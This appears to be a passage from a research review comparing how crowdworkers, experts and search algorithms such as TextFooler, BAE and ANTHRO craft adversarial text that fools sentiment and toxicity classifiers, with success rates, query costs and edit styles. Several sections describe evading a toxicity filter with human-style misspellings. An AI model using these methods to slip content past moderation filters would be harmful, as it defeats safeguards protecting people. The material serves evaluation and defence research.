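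Payment affects what workers try to achieve. If researchers paid a bonus for every claimed error, workers could earn it by mislabelling their own sentences. Nie and colleagues therefore paid bonuses only for verified errors, and they increased the pay as the rounds got harder. DynaSent paid workers $0.30 per task, even if all ten attempts failed, and another $0.30 if checkers confirmed that the workers had fooled the model. Workers had to confirm each claim before it counted. The researchers also temporarily barred workers who repeatedly failed to produce verified errors.

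Workers still have a reason to hurry under these rules, since they earn as much for an error found on the first attempt as for one found on the tenth. Half of ANLI's verified errors took their writers 156 seconds or less.

The conditions were very different in *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018). The question writers were enthusiasts of Quizbowl, a trivia competition in which each question is a paragraph of clues that become steadily easier. The target models treated the task as classification, choosing from thousands of possible answers. Writers had no time limit and could win prizes for questions used in live matches. The interface showed them the model's top five guesses and highlighted words by saliency, so they could see which clues the model relied on. TextFooler's word ranking gives an algorithm similar information.

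In one question, the answer was Johannes Brahms, and the model identified him from the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn". The writer changed the title to its original German, and the model failed. The writers produced 1,213 questions. In the first round, a neural network they had never seen answered 32.4% of the complete questions correctly, compared with 54.1% of ordinary ones. Human players did not find the new questions harder. In a test with 60 questions of each kind, they answered 89.7% of the adversarial questions and 84.2% of the ordinary ones correctly, a difference that could be due to chance.

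This shows that experts can write questions that are hard for models and easy for people. But these experts also had highlighting, prizes and unlimited time, so the result does not show how much their expertise contributed.

Dynabench's hate speech project also hired analysts instead of using ordinary crowdworkers. The analysts received training and regular feedback because hateful language depends heavily on context. They produced the highest verified rate of model errors of the four tasks, but hate speech may just be harder to classify. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to fool models more often than crowdworkers do, but had not tested this.

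### Habits of human adversaries

People tend to reuse a tactic that has worked once. In DynaSent's blank-page condition, many workers found they could fool the model by attributing an opinion to other people and then rejecting it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". Dozens of examples follow this pattern. Some workers also found more unusual tactics and used them repeatedly. A dataset built this way can contain thousands of examples that fool the model but expose far fewer distinct weaknesses.

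ANLI provides less direct evidence of the same habit. Nie and colleagues used some writers' examples only in the test sets, so models never trained on those writers' work. Before training on any ANLI data, RoBERTa scored 31.4% on these writers' examples and 31.1% on the full test set, so their examples were no harder. After training on all three rounds, it scored 49.7% on their examples and 53.7% overall. BERT and XLNet showed similar gaps. Nie and colleagues consider the difference negligible, but it suggests that a few points of the improvement came from learning particular writers' habits.

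It is harder to show that writers chose attacks to save effort, because a simple attack may also be effective. About 30% of hypotheses in ANLI's first round contained numbers, compared with 8% or 9% in MNLI. Nie and colleagues point out that most Wikipedia articles have dates in their first line, which gives writers an obvious detail to change. When the third round added other sources, the share fell to 15%. Writers may have used numbers because they were easy to find, but the models may also be weak at handling them. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) lists numerical reasoning among the most common kinds of reasoning in the data.

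DynaSent gave crowd workers a clearer shortcut. Its model could not output "mixed", so it always mislabelled sentences that combined praise and complaint. Potts and colleagues say that writing such sentences was a common strategy and one reason for the low success rate, since checkers often chose "mixed" instead of the label the worker had intended. Checkers labelled 18% of the crowd-written training sentences as mixed, compared with 4% of those taken from real reviews. Some workers may have misunderstood the task rather than looked for an easy way to finish it.

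Writers may also learn the weaknesses of the one model they see. The best evidence comes from the Quizbowl study, where questions written against a neural network had little effect on a retrieval system, which looks for matching words in stored text. Questions written against the retrieval system, however, also fooled neural networks.

Simply testing a second copy of the target model is less informative. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports that a newly trained copy answered 26.6% of the adversarial questions correctly, compared with 10.3% for the copy that writers had attacked. The researchers had kept only questions that the attacked copy got wrong, so some gap would appear even if writers had learned nothing about that copy.

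The effect seems small in ANLI. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored about four points below XLNet on the third round, though it was slightly better on ordinary data. For the fourth round, Dynabench used two models with different architectures as targets, partly to keep writers from tailoring their examples to one. Kiela and colleagues also recommend testing new models on every earlier round, because writers who focus on the latest weakness may not notice when an old one returns.

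## Who does better when both attack the same texts?

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, a word-substitution study by Mozes and colleagues, reports the only experiment in which people and search algorithms attacked the same texts under nearly the same rules. People fooled the classifier on about half of the film reviews they attacked, more often than two of the four algorithms but far less often than the other two. Many of their edits also changed the review's sentiment, however, and people ranked below all four algorithms once independent readers had checked the labels.

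### The set-up

Mozes and colleagues recruited 43 experienced crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk. The target model was a version of RoBERTa with 125 million parameters, trained to classify film reviews from IMDb as positive or negative. It labelled 93.8% of ordinary test reviews correctly.

Each participant completed four tasks, with four reviews in each. In the first, they wrote reviews with a given sentiment, and in the second, reviews meant to fool the model. In the third, they could replace any word in existing reviews with any other. In the fourth, which was the experiment itself, they again replaced single words, without adding or deleting any, but had to preserve the meaning and grammar. Technical errors spoiled two submissions, which left 170 reviews.

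In the last two tasks, participants had to submit at least 15 versions of a review before moving on to the next. After each submission, they saw how the model's prediction had changed. The interface also coloured each word by its saliency, though participants could switch the colours off.

The researchers then ran TextFooler, Genetic, BAE and SememePSO on the same 170 reviews, against the same model. People and algorithms made the same kind of edit. To preserve meaning, the algorithms had built-in filters that rejected unsuitable words, while people had only an instruction.

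A different group of people judged the results, with 120 rating the sentiment of the texts from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive) and another 120 rating how natural they sounded. Each text received three or four ratings on average. A text counted as positive if its average sentiment was above 3 and as negative if it was below. On the unaltered reviews, these averages correlated with the IMDb labels (r = 0.89), so the raters were a reasonable check.

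For each successful human attack, the raters saw the first version that flipped the model's label. This may have put the human attackers at a slight disadvantage, since someone who flipped the label on the sixth submission still had nine more to make and might have found a better version later.

### Success, and what was left of it

When participants could swap in any word, they fooled the model on 86% of the reviews. When they had to preserve the meaning, this fell to 49%. Much of the earlier success probably came from edits that changed the review's sentiment, so the model's new label was correct. Academic researchers with experience in natural language processing also tried the fourth task and did worse than the crowdworkers, although the study gives no figure for them. Perhaps they were stricter about preserving the meaning.

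The main results are as follows. The valid yield in the fourth column is the product of the two columns before it.

| Attack | Success rate | Label preservation | Valid yield | Substitution rate | Queries | Grammar errors per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | about 28% | 7.5% | 10.9 | 11.2 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | about 33% | 6.9% | 3,558 | 11.1 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | about 35% | 4.0% | 293 | 15.0 |
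| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | about 92% | 8.4% | 515 | 11.7 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | about 82% | 5.4% | 140,956 | 11.0 |

The label preservation figures cover only the attacks that fooled the model. The substitution rates and query counts are averages over the examples that fooled the model and kept their sentiment. The grammar figures cover all 170 reviews, and the unaltered originals averaged 10.8 errors.

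The algorithms' success rates don't seem specific to one copy of the model. Against a second RoBERTa classifier, Genetic succeeded on 42.9% of the reviews, BAE on 42.3%, TextFooler on 98.8% and SememePSO on 100%. Nobody tested people against the second classifier.

People have a higher success rate than Genetic and BAE but a lower valid yield, because readers saw the original sentiment in only 58% of the reviews people used to fool the model. The valid yields are roughly 48 reviews for people, 56 for Genetic and 60 for BAE, and differences that small could easily be chance. TextFooler's 157 and SememePSO's 139 are clearly higher.

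People preserved the sentiment much more often when they failed to fool the model. Readers agreed with the original label for 90% of these failed attempts, so participants did not ignore the instruction throughout. Many of the edits that flipped the model's label probably changed the review's actual sentiment, making the new label correct. The algorithms show the same pattern less strongly. BAE preserved the sentiment in 97% of its failed attempts and 82% of its successful ones.

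Payment may have contributed. The study describes a flat fee of $12.40 per person, whereas people writing examples for Adversarial NLI earned bonuses only for errors that other people had confirmed. A participant who had spent ten submissions on careful synonyms therefore risked little by trying a cruder swap. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) reanalysed the data and found that people had sometimes swapped "best" for "worst" or "love" for "hate", though some of the algorithms' swaps were just as bad.

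The valid yields are approximate because the researchers left out 80 texts with an average sentiment rating of exactly 3.0, which their rule counted as neither positive nor negative. The preservation rates describe only the texts that remained, while the success rates cover all 170 reviews. They did not report how the 80 texts were divided among the attacks. If the 80 included 6 of the 83 successful human examples, about 45 of the remaining 77 would have kept their sentiment, for a yield of 26%. If they included 20, the yield would be 21%. Both figures count a text rated 3.0 as a failure to preserve the label, which is debatable because readers did not see the opposite sentiment in it either. No plausible division would bring the human yield close to TextFooler's.

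The algorithms' preservation rates look high compared with other evidence. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people read texts altered by nine attacks and labeled 71.86% of them correctly, compared with 88.78% of the originals. On texts from two of the attacks, they did little better than guessing. TextFooler's 92% yield shouldn't be taken as typical of search algorithms.

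### One review, five attacks

One review from the study recommends a film to anyone who has trouble sleeping, and calls it one of the "dullest" the reviewer has ever seen. The model correctly labelled it negative. This is what each attack did to it:

| Version | "dullest" became | Other words replaced | Model's label | Naturalness (1–5) | Sentiment (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | negative | 4.5 | 1.9 |
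| Person | "simplest" | 6 | positive | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Genetic | unchanged | 14 | negative | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| BAE | "liest" | 0 | positive | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| TextFooler | "neatest" | 0 | positive | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| SememePSO | "deepest" | 0 | positive | 4.3 | 1.0 |

Three of the algorithms changed the model's classification by replacing a single word, "dullest". The person also replaced "dullest", but made six other swaps, including "trouble sleeping" to "difficulty resting" and "boggles" to "amazes". The Genetic algorithm left "dullest" unchanged. It turned "pop in this movie" into "dad in this movie" and "big name stars" into "big naming stars", and the model still classified the review as negative.

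The raters gave the review the lowest possible score for sentiment even after TextFooler swapped in "neatest", a word of praise. The rest of the review still recommends the film as a cure for insomnia, so a reader will probably take "neatest" as sarcasm. If the review had been a single sentence, the same swap could have reversed its meaning.

An attack is therefore less likely to change the true label of a long review than of a short one. In *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), ten volunteers labeled texts altered by five automated attacks. For four of the attacks, the volunteers recovered the original sentiment in 87% to 91% of full IMDb reviews, but only 65% to 70% of film-review sentences of about 20 words. The attacks had also replaced a larger share of the words in the sentences, so length isn't the whole explanation. Still, the high preservation rates in the comparison with people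 may be partly due to the choice of long texts.

### Do people's edits sound more natural?

People's word changes made reviews sound less natural than those of three of the four algorithms did. Mozes and colleagues took the examples that had kept their sentiment and measured how far each one's naturalness rating had dropped from that of the original review. Among the successful attacks, people's examples lost an average of 0.50 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.67 for TextFooler, 0.20 for BAE and 0.17 for SememePSO. Genetic's examples gained 0.16, which may just be noise in the ratings.

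The researchers compared the attacks using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. They were making 20 comparisons, which raises the odds that one of them looks significant by luck, so they used 99.75% confidence intervals instead of the usual 95%. These are the comparisons for successful attacks:

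| People compared with | Estimated difference (d) | 99.75% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 0.55 in Genetic's favour | 1.22 in Genetic's favour to 0.12 in people's |
| BAE | 0.23 in BAE's favour | 0.88 in BAE's favour to 0.42 in people's |
| SememePSO | 0.26 in SememePSO's favour | 0.81 in SememePSO's favour to 0.30 in people's |
| TextFooler | 0.13 in people's favour | 0.41 in TextFooler's favour to 0.67 in people's |

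Every interval includes zero, so none of the differences is statistically significant. This doesn't show that people and algorithms write equally natural examples, because the data are also compatible with a large advantage for Genetic, BAE or SememePSO. For Genetic, an ordinary 95% interval would exclude zero, running from about 1.0 to 0.1 in its favour. Someone who had planned only that comparison would have concluded that people's successful edits did more damage to naturalness.

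The intervals are wide mainly because few human examples were left to compare. Their width suggests about 40 examples, whereas multiplying the success and preservation rates gives 48. The texts rated exactly 3.0 could account for the difference, in which case people's valid yield would be closer to 24% than 28%.

People did have a clear advantage over BAE among the attacks that failed to fool the model. Their failed attempts lost only 0.14 points of naturalness, compared with 1.30 for BAE's, but failed attacks are of little use to an adversary.

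The grammar results are similar. An automatic checker found an average of 10.8 errors in the original reviews, which are informal and lack capital letters and many apostrophes. Only BAE stood out, with an average of 15.0 errors per review, and it added errors to 92.4% of the texts. People added errors to 34.7%, fewer than TextFooler (56.5%) and about the same as Genetic (37.1%). SememePSO added errors to the fewest texts, 22.4%.

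### Are people more efficient?

Mozes and colleagues most emphasise how few queries people needed, an average of 10.9, while some algorithms needed thousands. By the published counts, TextFooler used 47 times as many queries as a person, and SememePSO almost 13,000 times as many. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin later wrote that people created their examples "much more effortlessly" than automated attacks did.

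These counts are averages over valid successes, so they leave out the queries each adversary made on failures. People failed on about half of the reviews, after an average of 17.5 queries, and many of their successes did not keep the sentiment. If the examples that lost their sentiment took as many queries as those that kept it, people made about 2,400 queries across the 170 reviews and produced roughly 48 valid examples, or about 50 queries per valid example. TextFooler almost never failed, and the same calculation gives it about 570 queries per valid example, so the gap is now a factor of 11.

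The 10.9 queries also exclude those used to compute the saliency colours, while TextFooler's count includes the queries it uses to rank the words. Computing the colours only once per review, at about 215 queries each, would add some 36,500 queries to people's total.

| Attack | Queries per valid success, as published | All queries divided by valid examples (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| People, excluding saliency | 10.9 | 50 |
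| People, including saliency | – | 810 |
| TextFooler | 515 | 570 |
| BAE | 293 | 1,060 |
| Genetic | 3,558 | 19,000 |
| SememePSO | 140,956 | 172,000 |

With saliency included, people no longer beat TextFooler. They would still beat Genetic and SememePSO by a wide margin, but those two attacks are unusually inefficient.

It may be unfair to count all the saliency queries against the human participants, because they may not have made much use of the saliency information. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin found almost no correlation between a word's saliency and how early participants replaced it (r = −0.05). Examples in which people had replaced more salient words were somewhat more likely to fool the model (r = 0.26), but this could happen even if participants had ignored the saliency colours and picked words that mattered to the sentiment. An experiment that gave saliency to only half of the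 participants would show how much it helped. Until someone runs one, the number of queries people need per valid example can only be placed between 50 and 810.

Participants had also practised on the same model. The third task alone required at least 60 submissions from each participant, and in the fourth they could use whatever they had learned about the model. The query count doesn't include this practice either.

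Query counts also leave out the time people spent. Participants took an average of 111 minutes to complete the fourth task, or about 28 minutes per review. Across all 43 people, that makes nearly 80 hours of work, or about 100 minutes for each valid example. The standard deviation was 120 minutes, so a few people who left the page open may have inflated the average, but the task would still have taken effort at half that time.

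Paying 43 participants $12.40 each cost $533, or roughly $11 per valid example. That payment covered all four tasks, so the fourth task's share was smaller, but the researchers had expected the work to take less than an hour. At $12.40 an hour, the time participants actually spent on the fourth task would have cost about $20 per valid example. Neither figure includes payment for the raters. TextFooler needs a few hundred queries to a small model for each valid example, and a developer can run these on their own computer at almost no cost.

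Whether people are more efficient therefore depends on whether queries or people's time is scarcer. Guo and colleagues point out that an attacker on a commercial service has to pay for queries, and that many similar inputs may reveal the attack. Such an attacker would have good reason to prefer a person who needs 11 attempts. Developers testing their own model can make as many queries as they like, so the cost of people's time matters much more to them.

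### What algorithms can do with fewer queries

The study let the algorithms run until they succeeded or ran out of options. Mozes and colleagues suggest testing them with as few attempts as people had. Nobody seems to have done exactly that, but later work that limits the number of attempts gives some idea of the likely result.

TextFooler depends heavily on being allowed many queries. Guo and colleagues ran it against BERT on IMDb reviews and limited its queries. It succeeded on 40.3% of the reviews with 400 queries, 66.0% with 700 and 75.0% with 1,000. With 15, it couldn't finish ranking the words in a typical review. People's success rate of 48.8% seems good by comparison, although people and TextFooler attacked different models.

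Some of TextFooler's queries are avoidable. In *BufferSearch*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) recorded which swaps had lowered the model's confidence in earlier texts, and used that record to skip unpromising swaps in later ones. This cut the average number of queries on IMDb from 694 to 502, with almost no loss of success. Participants in the human experiment could learn from their earlier reviews in much the same way. Lv and colleagues also tested an attack that picks its changes at random. It needed only 125 queries and lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDb from 90.9% to 62.8%, fooling the model on about 31% of the reviews it had classified correctly. People did better with far fewer visible queries.

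Other attacks achieve much more with few queries. The method in *LBA* uses only the model's label, not its confidence. It first replaces random words with synonyms until the label flips, which is quick but changes far more of the text than necessary. It then uses the remaining queries to find versions with fewer and better changes. Guo and colleagues report that this approach fooled BERT on IMDb reviews 87.3% of the time within 400 queries. On film-review sentences of about 20 words, it succeeded 90.7% of the time within 50 queries.

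Most of those successes also kept their original sentiment, as judged by volunteers. With a budget of 700 queries, the attack succeeded on 88.8% of IMDb reviews, and the volunteers' labels matched the original sentiment 90.6% of the time, for a valid yield of about 80%. With a budget of 100 queries, it succeeded on 93.6% of the sentences, and the labels matched 70.4% of the time, for a yield of about 66%. Both yields are more than twice what people achieved, but the volunteers read only 50 examples of each kind, and the target was again BERT rather than RoBERTa.

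An attacker can also train a language model in advance to rewrite texts so that they fool the target. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), such a model succeeded on 85.5% of texts from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, using 48 queries per text. A search attack that averaged 52 queries succeeded on 67.7%. The attack that came closest to the trained model's success rate used 976 queries. The figure of 48 excludes training, just as the figure of 10.9 for people excludes their practice.

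None of these experiments used as few as 11 or 15 queries, and the lowest query counts are for short texts, which offer fewer words to choose from. A person may well be the better adversary when the text is a long review and only a dozen attempts are allowed. With a few hundred queries, a good algorithm probably beats the crowdworkers of 2021 on both success and valid yield.

### A single experiment

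No replication of the comparison is known as of October 2026. The 2022 paper by Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin reanalyzes the same 170 reviews, which it describes as the only existing dataset of human word-level attacks. It lists several gaps that a replication could fill. All the texts are film reviews, and the researchers had no information about the participants' command of English or experience with similar tasks, either of which could affect how well they attack.

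Mozes and colleagues suspected that formal writing, such as journalism, would be harder to attack because fewer replacement words would pass unnoticed. They also wondered whether allowing only single-word swaps was too strict even for people, and proposed letting them rephrase. Rephrasing would be a fairer test of what people are good at, but the results would be comparable only if the algorithms could rephrase too.

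The target model is also old. Guo and colleagues' attack fooled a version of GPT-4o on 71.7% of film-review sentences within 50 queries, replacing about a fifth of the words, but there is no human result to compare with that figure.

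## How do the edits differ in wording and sentence structure?

Even when people and algorithms are limited to swapping one word for another, they choose different words. The best evidence is the 2022 reanalysis by Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, which compared the swaps that crowdworkers and four algorithms made in the same 170 film reviews. It covers only edited reviews that kept their original sentiment, according to independent readers, but includes both successful and failed attacks on the model. The comparison uses 1,303 swaps by people and between 946 and 2,437 by each algorithm.

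### Common words and rare words

Algorithms tend to replace common words with rarer ones, such as "annoying" with "galling". The researchers measured this by taking the natural logarithm of each word's count in the target model's training data and subtracting the new word's value from the old word's. The difference averaged 0.6 for people's swaps, so the old word was typically about 1.8 times as common as the new one (e^0.6 ≈ 1.8). For TextFooler it averaged 2.5, a factor of about 12.

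| Attack | Old word more common by a factor of about | Effect size of that difference (d) | Embedding distance | Sentiment words among those removed | Sentiment words among those inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| Genetic | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 19.7% | 14.3% |
| BAE | 7.4 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 16.5% | 4.3% |
| SememePSO | 11 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 21.8% | 20.8% |
| TextFooler | 12 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 19.8% | 14.2% |

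People probably choose words they already use, such as "producers" for "makers". TextFooler chooses words whose embeddings are close to the original word's, so it replaced "good" with "buen" and "like" with "iove", apparently a misreading of "love". Rare words may help an attack succeed, because a classifier that has hardly ever seen "galling" may treat it as neutral, while a reader recognises a complaint. But a defender could also detect the attack by looking for words that seldom appear in film reviews, a check that would catch fewer human edits.

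Two words can be equally common and still mean opposite things. One of people's most evenly matched pairs was "bad" and "great".

Embedding distance roughly measures how far apart two words are in meaning. It equals 1 minus the cosine similarity of the words' embeddings, and the researchers used embeddings that place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. The distance is small between "awful" and "terrible" and large between "story" and "escudos", a swap TextFooler made. By this measure, people's swaps were closer in meaning than those of every algorithm except Genetic.

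People's average distance of 0.47 looks better than it should because most of their label-preserving attacks failed to fool the model, and those failures used closer swaps. The average was 0.44 for failed attacks and 0.52 for successful ones, not far from TextFooler's 0.58.

TextFooler's figure is puzzling because the original algorithm accepts only neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7, so no distance should exceed 0.3. The version in this study may have had a lower threshold, or the researchers may have measured distance with different embeddings. The measure also skips any pair in which one word has no embedding, which removed 24% of people's swaps and 42% of BAE's. BAE sometimes inserts fragments such as "liest", so the real distance between its swaps and the originals may be greater than 0.69.

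Embeddings ignore context, so they may make people's word substitutions look less similar than they are. One of the most distant pairs in the human edits was "guard" and "kilter". These words have little in common on their own, but the person was probably changing "off guard" to "off kilter".

Comparing whole reviews avoids that problem. People's versions were the closest to the originals overall, with an average Universal Sentence Encoder distance of 0.035, compared with 0.044 to 0.064 for the algorithms. Among successful attacks alone, the versions from BAE (0.022) and Genetic (0.034) were closer than people's (0.043), but no algorithm differed significantly from people.

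The last two columns of the table show how many of the words had a score in a standard sentiment lexicon. People usually added about as many opinion words as they removed. BAE mostly removed them, for example by replacing "enjoyed" with "cut".

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin conclude that people target sentiment words more than algorithms do. The difference is statistically significant only against BAE for the words removed, but against every algorithm except SememePSO for the words inserted. The algorithms' preference for rare words may explain part of the difference in inserted words. A lexicon is less likely to list "galling" than "annoying", so a rare sentiment word can be counted as neutral.

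All these significance tests treat each swap as an independent observation, but 43 people made the 1,303 human swaps, about 30 each, and swaps by the same person resemble each other. The frequency gap is probably large enough to remain significant in a test that accounts for this, but some of the smaller differences may not be.

### Where and when people edit

The study measures a word's position as a percentage of the review's length, so the third word of ten is at 30%. People, TextFooler and SememePSO changed words near the beginning and end more often than in the middle, while BAE and Genetic spread their changes evenly.

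Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin suggest that readers pay more attention to the beginning and end of a text. But TextFooler and SememePSO show the same pattern even though they don't process text from left to right, so the cause may lie in the reviews, which often open or close with a verdict. BAE doesn't show this pattern, although it ranks words by deletion just as TextFooler does. This may be because BAE failed on most of the reviews, and a greedy search that fails keeps working down its ranking, changing words throughout the text.

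People's swaps at the beginning and end changed the model's confidence about as much as their swaps in the middle, so editing there did not seem to help them.

The order of the attempts mattered more. If a person's second submission changes "bad" to "weak" and the model's confidence in "negative" falls from 95% to 80%, the gain for that attempt is 15 points. On average, gains were largest in the first few submissions and dropped sharply after the sixth, although participants had to make at least 15. They may have run out of good ideas, or the model's confidence may already have been too low to fall much further.

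Saliency was only weakly related to these gains. When people replaced more salient words, the model's confidence tended to fall further, but the correlation was 0.12, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. A person who knows that "dullest" matters more than "movie" can choose which word to attack, but still doesn't know whether "simplest" will work better than "slowest" as a replacement.

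### Misspellings

People constantly misspell words online, often on purpose, but word swaps leave these misspellings out. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected more than 600,000 of them from about 18 million texts, most of which were toxic or hateful comments. Their attack, ANTHRO, takes its replacements from this collection.

ANTHRO finds the variants of a word mainly by sound. In the main experiments, it keeps the first two letters, drops later vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with similar sounds sharing a digit. It also matches lookalikes such as "0" for "o". Both "democrats" and "demokRATs" become DE5263. They also differ by only one letter, ignoring capitals, so ANTHRO accepts the second as a spelling of the first. The rest of the method is a greedy search much like TextFooler's.

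The main comparison is with TextBugger, an attack that makes typos by rule, such as by swapping neighbouring letters. People misspell words in more varied ways. They stretch a word ("dirrrty"), hyphenate it ("de-pres-sion"), capitalise part of it to make a point ("democRATs") or spell it as it sounds ("republikan"). A reader can usually still hear the original word in these misspellings, but TextBugger's typos can obscure it, as when "dumb" becomes "dub".

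Many typos produced by rules are also rare in human writing. Le and colleagues generated every variant of five swear words that each attack could produce, and checked which ones at least 50 Reddit users had written. This was true of 82% of ANTHRO's variants and 52% of TextBugger's. When they checked variants of more than 3,000 offensive words against 34 million news comments, the shares were 56% and 7%. ANTHRO had an advantage because its collection came from similar sites.

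ANTHRO, which uses human spellings, was more successful than TextBugger against RoBERTa but less successful against BERT. Averaged over three datasets of abusive comments, it succeeded on 85% of texts against RoBERTa, compared with 79% for TextBugger, and on 75% against BERT, compared with 83%. Much of the difference is due to capitals, because this version of BERT ignored them, so changing "democrats" to "democRATs" had no effect on it.

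Human spellings were harder to correct than machine-generated ones. A spelling corrector cut the average success rate of TextBugger, which generates its own misspellings, by 14.7 percentage points, and that of ANTHRO, which uses human spellings, by 7.5. An attack that could choose from both kinds of spelling did best, and after correction it still succeeded on about 83% of texts against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa.

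Le and colleagues showed people an original comment with one version from each attack and asked which version preserved its meaning better. Crowdworkers chose ANTHRO's 82% of the time and professional annotators 75%, where 50% would mean no preference. When asked which version a person was more likely to have written, the two groups chose ANTHRO's 71% and 70% of the time, respectively. The study did not score readability separately, but "intelligible" was one of the reasons people gave for their choices, with "faiilure" as a good example and "faioure" as a bad one. Each figure is based on only about 50 observations. Because the judgements are relative, they don't show how many of the altered comments would keep their original label, so ANTHRO's valid yield is unknown.

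The comparison isolates the effect of the spellings quite well, because ANTHRO ranks words by TextBugger's method and differs mainly in the spellings it substitutes. Another test shows how much the search contributes. Le and colleagues tested Perspective, a toxicity detector that news sites use, on 200 toxic comments. Putting human spellings into half of each comment at random lowered its precision from 0.95 to 0.82. When a search chose from both human and rule-made spellings, precision fell to 0.12.

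So ANTHRO is evidence about what people write rather than how they attack a model. Some of the original writers may have wanted to get past a filter, but others were joking, insulting someone or typing badly, and none saw the target model's output.

### Rewriting the sentence

Swaps and misspellings don't change sentence structure. Some automated attacks, such as the syntactic paraphraser and AdvExpander, do change it, but in set ways. People who can write freely also change who is speaking or what the sentence implies, as some DynaSent workers did.

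Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, measured how human and automated edits to the same texts differ. Their algorithm generates paraphrases with translation models and tests them on the target model. Of the paraphrases that fool the model, it returns the one that a scoring formula rates closest in meaning to the original. For each of 100 sentences from film reviews, three crowdworkers had ten attempts to write a version that fooled the model but kept the meaning. They saw the result of each attempt, then picked the version they thought was closest to the original.

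The researchers compared the edits by character edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Changing "What is" to "What's" counts as two. People's edits averaged 43.3 characters and the algorithm's averaged 9.0. At five or six characters per word, including the space, that is roughly eight words for people and fewer than two for the algorithm. For questions about images, the averages were 18.1 for people and 6.2 for the algorithm.

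Ribeiro and colleagues also turned the algorithm's edits into general rules, some as slight as changing "movie" to "film" or "is" to "was". The "is" to "was" rule alone flipped 4% of their sentiment model's correct predictions.

Edit distance measures how much of a text changed, but not how its structure changed. Adding "not" takes four characters and reverses the meaning, while moving a clause to the front takes dozens and may not change the meaning at all. More detailed descriptions of free rewriting come from projects where people edited texts to change the correct label. These edits show what people change when they aren't limited to single words, though the edited texts are not adversarial examples, because a model should change its answer when the correct label changes.

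In Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, crowdworkers reversed the sentiment of film reviews while avoiding unnecessary changes. The paper lists eight common kinds of edit, but not how often each occurred. Some workers turned a fact into a disappointed hope, writing that a film's world "is supposed to be fantastic". Others put "deep" in sarcastic quotation marks or added a complaint in brackets mid-sentence. Only two of the eight kinds, replacing a modifier and changing a rating, fit easily within a rule that only allows swapping one word for another.

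Experts made similar edits for *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020). A contrast set is a group of slightly altered versions of a test example, usually with a different correct label. In one review, the original says that the film has good jokes "but" fails to connect with its audience. The expert changed "but" to "and" and said that the film connects deeply, so the clause now adds to the praise instead of undercutting it. In another review, the expert was free to restructure the sentences but mainly replaced single words, changing "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy".

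Gardner and colleagues counted the kinds of edit for one task, in which a model decides which of two events in a news story happened first. Of 401 edited examples, 49% changed the order in which the text mentions the events, 31% changed a verb's tense and 24% changed a time word, for example from "once" to "before". Some examples had more than one kind of change. These high shares are unsurprising in a task about time and can't be generalized to film reviews. No algorithm edited the same sentences for comparison.

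### The writer or the rules?

People in the word-swap experiment could not restructure sentences, so their tidy edits are weak evidence of how they would attack without that restriction. They replaced about the same share of words as the algorithms did, but the rules may explain much of that similarity.

The size of an edit also depends on what the editor is trying to do. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, describe a program that looks for the smallest edit that changes a classifier's prediction. It masks the words that matter most according to the gradient, and a language model fills the gaps with text of any length. On 76 film reviews from the contrast sets, MiCE's edits amounted to 17.9% of the original's length in words and the experts' to 14.9%. MiCE and the experts could both insert and delete words, and both were meant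 to keep changes small. The large gap that Ribeiro and colleagues found does not appear here, although the experts were changing the correct label and MiCE only the prediction.

MiCE and the experts mostly changed different words. MiCE changed only 29.8% of the words that an expert changed. People also differ from each other in what they edit. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers. Of the places that at least one worker edited, both edited 25.5% overall, falling from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. If both workers made equally many edits, each shared about 41% of them with the other, or 32% if only replacements count. The experts and MiCE, working on reviews from the same collection, therefore agreed only a little less than two crowdworkers did.

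In one glowing review, MiCE flipped the prediction mainly by changing the score at the end from 7/10 to 4/10, and left much of the praise unchanged. Ross and colleagues suspected that the classifier relied heavily on such scores, and found that MiCE's smallest edits changed ratings far more often than their frequency would predict. People change ratings too, but in an example from Kaushik and colleagues, a worker who raised the score from 3 to 8 also changed the "worst" scenes to the "wildest". A person who wants the review to make sense has to change both, while MiCE can change only the score if that is enough to flip the prediction.

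The text that people start from also shapes what they write, as Potts and colleagues found when they compared editing with writing from scratch.

The algorithms' preference for rare words is harder to attribute to the rules, since people and algorithms were making the same kind of swap. But the preference is not fixed, because it depends on where the algorithms get their words. A designer could filter candidate words by frequency, or take them from human writing, as ANTHRO does for spelling.

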